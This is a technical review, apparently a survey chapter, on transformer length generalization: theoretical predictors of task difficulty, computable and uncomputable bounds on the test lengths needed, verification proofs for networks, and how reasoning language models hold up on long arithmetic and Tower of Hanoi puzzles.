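| Theory | Main idea | "Hard" predictions correct | "Easy" predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
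| Star-free | Each head reads exactly one earlier position | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of and, or and not gates | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| TC⁰ | Shallow circuits that can also count | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count over earlier positions | 8 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| MPC | Many machines exchange messages in a few rounds | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| BAPO | Limited information passes from earlier to later text | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
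| Sensitivity | Functions that change with most bits are hard to learn | 1 of 1 | 4 of 5 |

C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 tasks correctly, the most of any theory that covers them all. But predicting "hard" every time would have got 10 right, as many as the star-free theory and more than the other four. If C-RASP's predictions were unrelated to the results, it would do this well about one time in 40. The tasks overlap, though, and researchers knew how transformers behave on some of them long before C-RASP existed.

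C-RASP correctly predicted that brackets of unlimited depth would be "easy", but only one of 135 networks generalized to size 256, a medium-sized one without a positional encoding. If that network had also failed, C-RASP would have scored 12 of 16.

Sensitivity's only wrong prediction was that binary addition would be easy. That prediction applies to checking a proposed sum, but the networks had to write out the sum themselves. A random proposed sum is almost always wrong, and flipping one bit usually leaves it wrong, so the average sensitivity of checking is close to zero.

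### Where C-RASP was wrong

Both tasks wrongly predicted to be "easy" involve brackets nested to a limited depth, one with a single type of bracket and the other with two. Networks trained at size 256 could handle that size, but none trained on sizes up to 32 could. The five-line program above does the first task, so a solution exists, but training on the smaller sizes did not produce one that works at larger sizes.

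The limited version may have been harder than the unlimited one because attention measures shares of the input. Without a depth limit, the network only has to tell whether the share of open brackets is zero, but with a limit of four it also has to recognize a share of 4/n, which shrinks as the input length n grows. The networks in the extraction study handled brackets of limited depth, but only up to three times their training length, compared with eight times here.

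The incorrect "hard" prediction was for one-hop induction, the task performed by an induction head that always uses the most recent earlier match. C-RASP can express related tasks, such as finding the symbol that most often followed the current one. It cannot express one-hop induction, for much the same reason that it cannot tell which symbol came last before a run of e's. Yet networks generalized on this task in 5 of the 27 combinations of size and positional encoding.

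Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failed prediction to how C-RASP models attention. Its counts correspond to heads that give every position equal weight, while a real head can give more weight to a particular symbol. To support this, they prove that one ordinary attention head can look up one of 2^m stored items with width proportional to m, but the size of a C-RASP program for the same task must grow at least as fast as 2^m/m.

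The one-hop result itself is weaker evidence, because random test strings rarely require a long search. The strings used four symbols, and each symbol after the first was equally likely to be any of the three that differed from the one before it. The chance that the most recent occurrence is more than g places back is therefore

(2/3)^(g−1),

ignoring the start of the string. This is about 6% for g = 8 and 0.05% for g = 20. A network that looked back only eight places would get about 94% of the long strings right, which is enough to pass. C-RASP with local tests can express this limited rule, so the successful networks may have learned a shortcut that the theory allows. Strings with the last match 100 places back would show whether they had.

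### Right predictions for the wrong reason

C-RASP correctly predicts that parity is hard, because no counting program computes it at every length. But the networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained in a separate experiment failed even on their training examples. These were four-layer transformers trained on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, and their accuracy on those examples was between 50% and 59% across five seeds. Only 256 different 8-bit strings exist, so each appeared about 256 times on average, and memorising 256 answers would have been enough to get every example right.

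This is a failure of training rather than of the architecture, and sensitivity explains it better. The four-layer construction in the second section shows that a transformer can compute parity at every length. Liu and colleagues' networks also learned parity at a fixed length when they were trained to output the parity so far after every symbol, which gave them easier intermediate answers to learn from.

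The same doubt applies to other correct predictions that a task would be hard. In the edge-existence task, a network reads a list of links and must say whether a particular link is in the list. No network learned this from final answers alone. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question first and labelled every link as a match or not, one combination of size and encoding generalised to size 256. On binary addition, accuracy at larger sizes improved with more data and varied widely between seeds, which also suggests a problem with learning. Two-hop and three-hop induction were hard, as C-RASP predicts, but that prediction rests on the same limitation that made its one-hop prediction wrong.

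The fix for a failure depends on its cause. Denser labels or more data may help when a network can represent the rule but training doesn't find it. If no network of fixed size can represent the rule at every length, the developer has to change the task's format or the architecture.

### Predictions about tasks, not networks

A prediction that a task is "easy" is even weaker evidence about a particular network, because the prediction depends only on the task and is the same for every network trained on it. Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, and Zhou and colleagues' networks generalized on sorting. But Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks could succeed or fail on longer lists depending on their starting weights.

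*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It suggests that a small transformer might find the program by chance, but that a large one with random starting weights would probably mix many computations chaotically until it found one worth strengthening. Generalisation also depends on the positional encoding. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, relative encodings worked for one-hop induction, but only networks without an encoding succeeded on brackets of unlimited depth. No encoding worked for every task, and none of the seven theories explains which one a task needs.

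## What can be proved about inputs larger than any tested?

For tasks with C-RASP programs, a theorem guarantees that an idealized learner will be correct on inputs of every length once its training inputs are long enough, but the theorem does not give the required length. If someone could calculate it, correct answers up to that length would guarantee correct answers on all longer inputs.

### How long is long enough?

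The shortcuts in the first section drop a carry after a fixed number of columns. Suppose a developer knows that a network either adds correctly or follows carries through at most k columns that sum to 9, where k is at most 50. The rule with k = 50 first fails on 52-digit numbers, so a network that correctly adds every pair of numbers with up to 52 digits must add correctly at every length. If k had no upper limit, no finite set of sums would be enough to prove this.

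One way to limit k is to limit the size of the rule's description. Writing down k takes about log₂ k binary digits, so a description of fixed size has room for only finitely many values of k. A fixed description size also allows only finitely many rules of other kinds, and *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) turns this into a general measure called *length complexity*. For rules with descriptions of size at most c, the length complexity is the smallest N such that any two rules that agree on every input of length N or less agree on all inputs.

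Yang and colleagues spell out how a learner could use this in principle:

1. Take an upper limit c on the size of the correct rule's description.
2. Calculate N, or any larger number, from c.
3. Collect the right answers to all inputs up to length N.
4. Go through the rules with descriptions of size at most c until one matches every answer.

The rule found in step 4 is correct on inputs of every length. Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee finding the correct rule from inputs shorter than N, because two different rules can fit all the data below that length. They acknowledge that the search in step 4 is impractical for most kinds of rule.

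For finite automata that read 0s and 1s, the calculation in step 2 is easy. If the automaton has at most c states, testing every input up to length 2c − 2 is enough to determine how it answers every input. Parity needs two states, so its answers on the seven strings of at most two symbols, including the empty string, distinguish it from every other function a two-state automaton can compute. With ten states, the length is 18 and the number of strings is 524,287.

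These figures hold only if the limit in step 1 is correct. For example, a three-state automaton can count 1s up to two and answer "even" from then on. It matches parity on all seven strings and first fails on 111.

N always exists, because only finitely many rules have descriptions of size c or less, but it may be impossible to calculate. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound on N exists exactly when some procedure can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule. With such a bound, one can decide this by comparing the two rules on every input up to that length. Conversely, if a decision procedure exists, one can use it to discard every pair of descriptions up to size c that define the same rule, then search for the shortest input that separates each remaining pair. The longest of those inputs gives N.

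Context-free grammars describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages. A learner that sees ever longer examples will eventually find the right grammar, but no procedure can calculate in advance how long those examples must be.

### Counting programs with small constants

Chen and colleagues found computable bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. A program of the one-layer kind answers "yes" to a string of n symbols if

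a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. For example, a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0 gives a majority vote. Inputs up to a length proportional to T² are enough to identify the program.

Larger constants require testing on longer inputs because they allow rules that are nearly the same. For example, "more than half of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 50/99 of the symbols are 1s" agree on every string of up to 98 symbols. They first differ at 99 symbols, when exactly 50 are 1s.

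In the two-layer kind, each of K heads in the first layer checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some fixed fraction. The second layer counts how often each check succeeds and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of n. The sufficient length is T raised to a power proportional to K. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and T were 100, the sufficient length would be 10,000 symbols for two heads and 100 million for four. Chen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a length of roughly T^K is necessary, at least when K is small compared with T.

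The proof treats each string as a path on a graph, which moves one step right for every symbol and one step up for every 1. Each head corresponds to a straight line from the starting point. The program's answer depends only on the fraction of the path that lies above each line. If two programs differ, they differ over a region of possible fractions. Since the constants are small whole numbers, this region cannot be extremely thin, so some path of limited length has fractions inside it.

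### A short input with the same statistics

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) starts from transformers instead of programs. Suppose a network gives every position equal attention, so its output depends only on the proportion of each symbol. It then produces nearly the same output for a string of 1,000,000 symbols with 618,034 a's as for a string of 1,000 symbols with 618 a's. If the correct rule also works this way, and the network agrees with it on the short string, the two must nearly agree on the long one.

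Real attention heads give some symbols more weight than others. The short string must therefore match the long one in the proportions of the symbols that the network attends to and in the proportions that the correct rule depends on. Izzo and colleagues show how to construct such a string.

Their theorem compares two one-layer limit transformers, the idealized networks from the previous section. If the outputs of the two differ by at most ε on every input up to length N, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every input of any length. The required N is

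O(max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²}),

where the O means "up to a constant factor" and the symbols stand for the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Bits of precision (values of 2^(−p) or less round to zero) |
| γ | Smallest nonzero gap between two attention scores possible at one position |
| L | Combined size of the two networks' weights, which limits how strongly the outputs react to the input |
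| Δ | Number of positions after which the positional encoding repeats |
| \|Σ\| | Number of different symbols |
| τ | How many places back a head can take relative position into account |
| ε | Largest permitted difference between the outputs |

The term 2^(p/γ) is the input length at which only the highest-scoring items keep any attention weight. A limit transformer multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length N. An item whose score is γ below the best one then has N^(−γ) times the best item's weight, which rounds to zero once N reaches 2^(p/γ). This happens at 256 symbols when p = 8 and γ = 1, but at more than four billion when p = 16 and γ = 0.5. The scaling also prevents the dispersion described earlier, so the theorem does not cover an ordinary transformer whose scores stay fixed as the input grows.

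The other term depends heavily on the number of symbols and on the period of the positional encoding. With L = τ = 1, and ignoring the constant factor, it takes these values:

| Symbols | Period Δ | Permitted difference ε | L²Δ⁷\|Σ\|⁶τ²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 640,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 819,200 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 million |

Even 6,400 symbols is too long for a complete check. The theorem requires agreement on every binary string up to that length, and the number of such strings has more than 1,900 digits.

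The bound is an upper limit, so shorter training inputs may be enough in practice. Izzo and colleagues checked whether the formula's trends hold by training one-layer networks on two tasks: calculating a wavy function of the balance between 0s and 1s, and averaging the symbols at evenly spaced positions. As the test inputs grew longer, the networks' loss levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value after training on longer inputs, and at a higher value when the function had more waves or the positions were farther apart. The argument suits both tasks well because their answers depend only on proportions, which a shorter input can reproduce. A shorter input cannot stand in for a carry that runs the full length of a number in this way.

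Testers normally measure average error instead of checking every input, and the theorem then needs a further assumption. If some symbols appeared only in inputs beyond a certain length, no bound could exist, because that length could be anything. Izzo and colleagues therefore assume that symbols are drawn independently, with the same probabilities at every length. Even then, the bound on the error for long inputs grows with the square root of ε, so an average difference of 0.01 on short inputs guarantees only that the average difference on long ones is at most on the order of 0.1.

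They also give a bound for a class of two-layer transformers, using a short string made from randomly chosen stretches of the long one. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. They estimate that a length of 1/ε raised to a power proportional to k² is sufficient for predicting the next symbol from earlier occurrences of the last k symbols, a task that generalizes the induction head's.

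### Equations written as strings

Bounds like these cannot extend to all of C-RASP. Yang and colleagues prove that no computable bound exists once programs reach depth two, where they can count the positions at which a comparison of other counts holds. The bracket-checking program in the previous section is one such program.

The proof uses a problem posed by David Hilbert in 1900, which was to find a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it has none.

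They first break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. A string represents a number by how often a letter occurs, so checking an addition only takes a comparison of counts. Multiplication is harder. The string for 2 × 3 = 6, with spaces added for legibility, is

xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY.

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program has to check that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's, but it can count only from the start of the string. The capital letters solve this by cancelling out earlier blocks. At every y, the number of z's so far must exceed the number of Z's by the number of x's. At every Y, there must be as many z's as Z's so far. Further counts check that the letters are in the right order.

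Yang and colleagues complete the program by joining the strings for all the small equations with separators and checking that each letter occurs equally often wherever its variable appears. A procedure that could decide whether a C-RASP program ever accepts anything would solve Hilbert's problem, so no such procedure exists. No procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent either, since one could be a program that rejects everything. The result of Chen and colleagues then implies that length complexity has no computable bound.

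A C-RASP program can check whether a string encodes a whole-number solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1, which excludes the trivial solution x = 1 and y = 0. The smallest such solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, and a string that encodes it needs x² copies of one letter, or about 3 × 10^18. On every shorter string, the program gives the same answers as a program that rejects everything. For C-RASP programs in general, the input length needed to distinguish two programs grows faster than any computable function of their size.

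The earlier bounds still hold because they apply to narrower classes. The two-layer programs of Chen and colleagues cannot add a constant to a comparison, so they cannot express a rule such as "at most four brackets are open". Izzo and colleagues assume that the output of the network's feed-forward part changes gradually with its input, but testing whether two counts are exactly equal seems to require a sudden jump.

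### When attention weights are rounded too

The result on C-RASP carries over to transformers that round their internal values but do not round the individual attention weights before averaging. A head in such a network can register one symbol among arbitrarily many. On real hardware, the attention weights also have limited precision. For networks that round these weights, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound on the length complexity. The length complexity is exponential in a polynomial of the network's precision, width and depth.

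The exponential growth is also provably unavoidable. A one-layer network with p bits of precision can implement the rule "accept if the string contains at least 2^p a's". A tester would see it reject every string shorter than 65,536 symbols at 16 bits of precision, and every string shorter than about 4.3 billion symbols at 32 bits.

Rounding makes the bound computable because it weakens the networks. They can count only up to a fixed threshold, so none can compute a majority vote correctly at every length. The bound is also far too large to use. At 32 bits per parameter, the 491-parameter adder from the first section takes nearly 16,000 bits to write down, and no test could reach a length exponential in that number.

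Yang and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs, since any learner might need impossibly long examples. This explanation seems doubtful for the failures described in earlier sections, because five-digit sums are enough to expose the carry-dropping network and short runs of consecutive integers expose the single-stage sorters. The theorem concerns the rules in a class that are hardest to tell apart, and most rules that people care about are much easier to distinguish.

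The theorem rules out a general method for computing a sufficient test length from the size of any C-RASP program, or of any transformer with unrounded attention weights. It does not rule out proving that a particular network is correct.

### Searching for an input that the network gets wrong

A verifier can prove a particular network correct by combining it with a correct program and checking that no input makes the two disagree. The simplest version of this problem is deciding whether any input makes a given transformer output "yes", and researchers have worked out how hard that is for several kinds of transformer.

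*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no procedure can always determine whether a transformer accepts at least one input, if the transformer has sufficiently detailed position information and attends only to the highest-scoring items. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) extends this result to softmax transformers with just two attention layers. The question becomes answerable if the network uses fixed-width numbers, or if the verifier considers only inputs up to some length n, but the worst cases remain very hard.

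*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that a transformer whose attention heads each read exactly one position can count to 2^(2^N) with a size that grows only polynomially with N. That count is about four billion for N = 5 and about 18 billion billion for N = 6. The shortest input that such a network accepts can therefore be doubly exponential in the network's size. This is worse than the exponential bound for networks with rounded attention weights, because a head that picks out the nearest match can track the order of symbols in more detail.

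| Kind of transformer | Can a procedure always decide whether it ever answers "yes"? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, unrounded attention weights | No | Yang and colleagues |
| Softmax, two attention layers | No | *The Counting Power of Transformers* |
| All arithmetic in numbers of fixed width | Yes, but at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME (problems whose solutions take up to exponential time to check) | Sälzer and colleagues |
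| Each head reads exactly one position | Yes, but the worst cases are believed to take doubly exponential time | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Inputs capped at length n | Yes, but NP-complete even when n is small enough to write out as n marks | Sälzer and colleagues |

All these results concern methods that must give an answer for every network in the class. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the results do not rule out incomplete methods, which may return no answer for some networks. One such method is to base a proof on how a particular network works.

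### Proofs for four numbers at a time

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very small scale. They trained 151 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward part. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

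A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. To find a shorter proof, the researchers studied how the networks worked. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer, then copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers has little effect.

One shorter proof relies on a property of this architecture. If a network is right on certain related inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The verifier therefore checks only those simpler inputs and assumes that the numbers come in the worst possible order. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume that each approximation's error does as much damage as possible. The researchers created 102 proof strategies, and the table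 compares three of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2^21 | 70% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. When an explanation described a network's internals more accurately, proofs of the same length generally gave better guarantees.

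The main obstacle to shorter proofs was the accumulation of small errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a simple approximation. In the real network, the errors in these approximations mostly cancel. A verifier who cannot explain why they cancel has to assume that they all add up, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues expect the same problem in deeper networks.

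Each of these proofs also holds only for a fixed number of inputs, so a proof for a network trained on lists of 20 numbers does not cover lists of 21. Gross and colleagues reused their strategies on separate networks trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, where the middle strategy guaranteed accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. Each proof took under two minutes, while brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3.

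The attention scores suggest why the proofs would not simply carry over to longer lists. If a number gets 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, the 50 in a list of one 50 and three 49s gets about 53% of the attention. In a list of one 50 and nineteen 49s, a network with the same scores would give the 50 only about 15% and would probably answer 49.

The guarantees also cover only average performance over random inputs. The carry-dropping network gets 99.97% of ten-digit sums right, so even a proof of its exact accuracy would show that it makes some errors but not which sums it gets wrong.

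Later work has used these proofs mainly to judge explanations of networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examined networks that combine two elements of a finite group, such as two ways of rearranging four objects. Earlier studies had given conflicting accounts of the algorithm these networks learn. The paper turned its own account and an earlier one into proofs, and the proof based on the new account gave better guarantees with less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this test for any causal explanation of a network. The group networks have only finitely many possible inputs, so the question of larger inputs does not arise for them.

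### Two hundred cases for every length

A proof that covers every length has to reduce infinitely many inputs to a finite number of cases. This is easiest for a network that works in small steps, such as an adder that reads one digit from each number at a time and stores whether there is a carry. Each step has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible situations. If the network writes the right digit and stores the right carry in all 200, it adds numbers of any length correctly, because every step begins in a situation that the verifier has checked.

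The argument fails if the memory can drift. An ordinary recurrent network stores its memory as decimal numbers, which may be slightly wrong after each step. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) describes LSTMs trained to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n no larger than 21. The best network was correct up to n = 72 but failed at 73 because its internal count was slightly inexact. Tests that stopped at three times the largest training n would have missed this failure.

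Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, prevent drift by forcing the network into one of a fixed set of states after every step. They also train it on the steps of the intended algorithm as well as the answers. The networks got perfect test scores on several algorithms. The design also makes it possible to prove them correct on inputs of any size by checking each transition between states.

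Papazov and colleagues use a fixed procedure to turn each trained controller into a discrete machine, then verify that this machine matches the intended algorithm exactly. The proof extends to the neural network itself only under extra assumptions, for example that the network's soft choices never give too much weight to the wrong option. The same limitation applies to readable programs extracted from transformers. Such a program may be easy to prove correct, but a separate proof has to show that the network follows it at every input length.

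Some proofs apply directly to trained networks. Mohsenvand describes a recurrent adder whose correctness at every length is proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. During training, the adder received the right carry after every step. A variant that received feedback only after the last step has no such proof. Mohsenvand's earlier work proved that a language model's arithmetic is exact at every length. Each step of the calculation depends on a limited view of the text, and only finitely many such views exist, so checking them all was enough.

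The newest of these proofs, by Mohsenvand, no longer requires training on intermediate steps. The network learned only from yes-or-no answers to questions about people linked by a series of statements, and it has to run more loops as the number of statements grows. The proof relies on the fact that the patterns the network uses depend on only two statements at a time. Adding statements can introduce new patterns but cannot remove the ones that support a "yes". The argument assumes that every statement names two different people, and this part of it covers only sets of statements without cycles.

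Researchers have certified trained networks at all input lengths, but only when each step of the network depends on a limited amount of information. According to Mohsenvand, earlier computer-assisted proofs about a trained transformer fixed its input size. An ordinary transformer that answers in a single pass is much harder to certify, because its attention heads read the whole input at once and their attention weights change as the input grows. If the task requires a softmax head to pick out a single item, the dispersion theorem of Veličković and colleagues implies that the head will eventually fail as the input grows.

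For a network like that, the realistic goal is a proof that covers inputs up to a stated size. In the earlier example, a head scores the right item 7 points above every competitor. A proof that this margin always holds would guarantee correct answers with up to 1,096 competitors.

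## Do large language models that reason step by step escape the problem?

A transformer that answers in a single pass uses the same number of layers for a ten-digit sum as for a thousand-digit one. Language models can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write takes another pass through the network, and later passes can read the earlier steps, so computation grows with the length of the chain. This lets models solve much larger problems, but those problems also need longer chains, and accuracy can decline as the chain grows.

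### Long sums, with and without working

By autumn 2026, language models had settled some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But they can still get arithmetic wrong, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out in *Close enough?*, and they often use tools for large calculations.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The prompt asked for just the answer, but a reasoning model may still work through a sum in hidden text first, so these results don't show what a model can do in a single pass.

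The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short Python script, which adds numbers of any length correctly. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

Multiplication is harder. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without written reasoning most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits and that every model failed at 15 digits.

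Altabaa and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning. They gave five language models most of the tasks they had used to test the seven theories, at sizes from 8 to 128, with three solved examples in each prompt. With reasoning switched off, every model scored below 90% at size 128 on 15 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were checking whether all (or any) of the bits are 1 and checking whether a particular link appears in a list. The models failed at majority votes, although small transformers trained only on that task had learned it and extended it to larger sizes. None of the theories predicted these results well. The best was right on 12 of the 17 tasks, while predicting "hard" for every task would have been right on 15.

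With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128. The exceptions included binary addition, combining three bits looked up by position, and the bracket tasks, where the complicated answer format probably caused the failures. In binary addition, between 3% and 25% of its responses, depending on the format, reached the length limit before giving an answer. Excluding those responses would raise its accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some medium sizes, but GPT-5 would still fail at size 128.

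The newest model that Altabaa and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 mini, dates from March 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the best ones at the end of 2026 can probably handle larger inputs than the models tested.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a public argument when they published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt explained the solution method. They interpreted this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

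A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised two objections. The first was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet models that failed these cases were marked wrong. The second was that the models had too little room to write their answers. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 14 need about 164,000.

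The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly right, but the output limit explains only part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. *Lost in Context* (2026) used at most 12 disks, which kept every problem within the models' output limits, and the models still made errors. It attributes some of these failures to "context anxiety", in which a model cuts its work short despite having room to continue, and the rest to a lack of capability. Context anxiety accounted for 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, both of which featured in the original dispute, and 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages don't show how often each model failed.

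Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models a simple rule for choosing the disk to move at each step, so the models didn't have to find a plan. They relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help. They asked for only the first part of the solution for ten disks and varied the number of moves requested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on, became less accurate as that number grew. Because the prompt supplied the rule, the models can't have failed for lack of a method. Raju and Netrapalli argue that small errors accumulated as the models applied the rule.

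*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends such tests to nine kinds of puzzle and includes newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It makes a similar argument about the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves and gives errors more chances to compound. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes:

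| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This would look like a sudden collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, even though the model is equally reliable at every move. A sharp drop is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning has broken down.

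### Compounding errors or a broken procedure?

A model with a constant error rate and a model whose procedure stops working at some size can both fail on large problems, but they need different remedies. If errors are independent and occur in 0.1% of steps, the model can repeat each step three times and take a majority vote. The error rate per step then falls to about 3 in a million, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 99.7%. Voting doesn't help with a faulty procedure, because the model makes the same mistake all three times.

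A tester can plot accuracy against the number of steps to distinguish a model with a constant error rate per step from one that has learned a procedure with a fixed limit. If the error rate is p, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − p)^n, so doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy. A procedure with a fixed limit stays perfect up to that limit and then fails.

Raju and Netrapalli found that neither pattern described their models well. In their account, small errors in attention build up over the whole text, and the model gives a wrong answer once their combined size crosses a threshold. They assume that the combined error has q independent parts, each following a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the length c. When q is 2, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

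1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures how noisy the model is. The table compares this curve with the two simpler ones. All three are set so that accuracy passes through 50% at about 693 steps.

| Steps | Constant error rate of 0.1% | Accumulating noise | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| 500 | 61% | 74% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 8% | 0% |

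A tester who measured 98% accuracy at 300 steps and extrapolated assuming a constant error rate would expect about 95% at 600 steps, but with accumulating noise the figure would be 60%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the results well. The fit is weaker evidence for their attention-based explanation, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth declines, and a version of the formula in which the errors grow more slowly fitted about equally well.

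The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy was erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods at different lengths. When their prompt made it follow one specific digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted again. Labeling each digit's place also helped. On multiplication, Gemini 2.5 Flash with these labels did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

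A more direct check for accumulating noise is to run each step in a fresh context that contains only the current state, a baseline that *LEAD* (2026) calls atomic decomposition. If the error rate per step then stays the same from early to late in the problem, the long context was probably causing the decline, though the remaining errors can still compound.

A broken procedure can also produce the same success curve as random errors. The imaginary network from the first section always fails when a carry has to pass through four columns that sum to 9. Its accuracy on random sums of n digits is about 0.999955^(n − 4), the same shape that a constant error rate would produce, because the chance of meeting such a chain is the same at every column. To tell the two apart, a tester has to plot accuracy against the length of the carry chain, or run the same sums several times with slightly different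 wording. A faulty procedure would keep failing on the same sums, while random errors would fall on different ones.

This affects how to interpret the addition results from Bie and colleagues. Most of the errors came from shifting one number sideways before adding, or from getting a carry wrong when a column's total, including any incoming carry, was 9 or 10. The carrying errors looked largely random, as if the model were equally likely to err at each of these borderline columns. About 19% of the columns in a long random sum are borderline. With a 1% chance of error at each, a model would get about 83% of 100-digit sums right if it made no other mistakes.

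But random sums can't rule out a limit on how far the models can pass a carry. By the probabilities in the first section, only about 21 of the 10,000 test sums for each model would contain a carry that passes through four or more columns that each sum to 9.

The choice of test sizes can also mislead. GPT-5 splits long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and its accuracy was noticeably higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Testing it at 30, 60 and 90 digits would have covered only lengths where its accuracy was higher.

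### Several rough methods at once

Studies of language models' internals suggest that they do arithmetic differently from a person working on paper. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of several models, mainly from the Llama family, that produce the answer in a single pass, and found a collection of heuristics. Each heuristic responds to a simple pattern, such as the answer falling within a certain range, and raises the scores of answers that fit. None is reliable alone, but together they usually favour the right answer.

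Bolton and colleagues summarise other research, which found that models represent numbers partly as repeating waves. Slow waves encode a number's approximate size, and fast ones encode properties such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the representation forms a helix and that models add two numbers by combining their helices.

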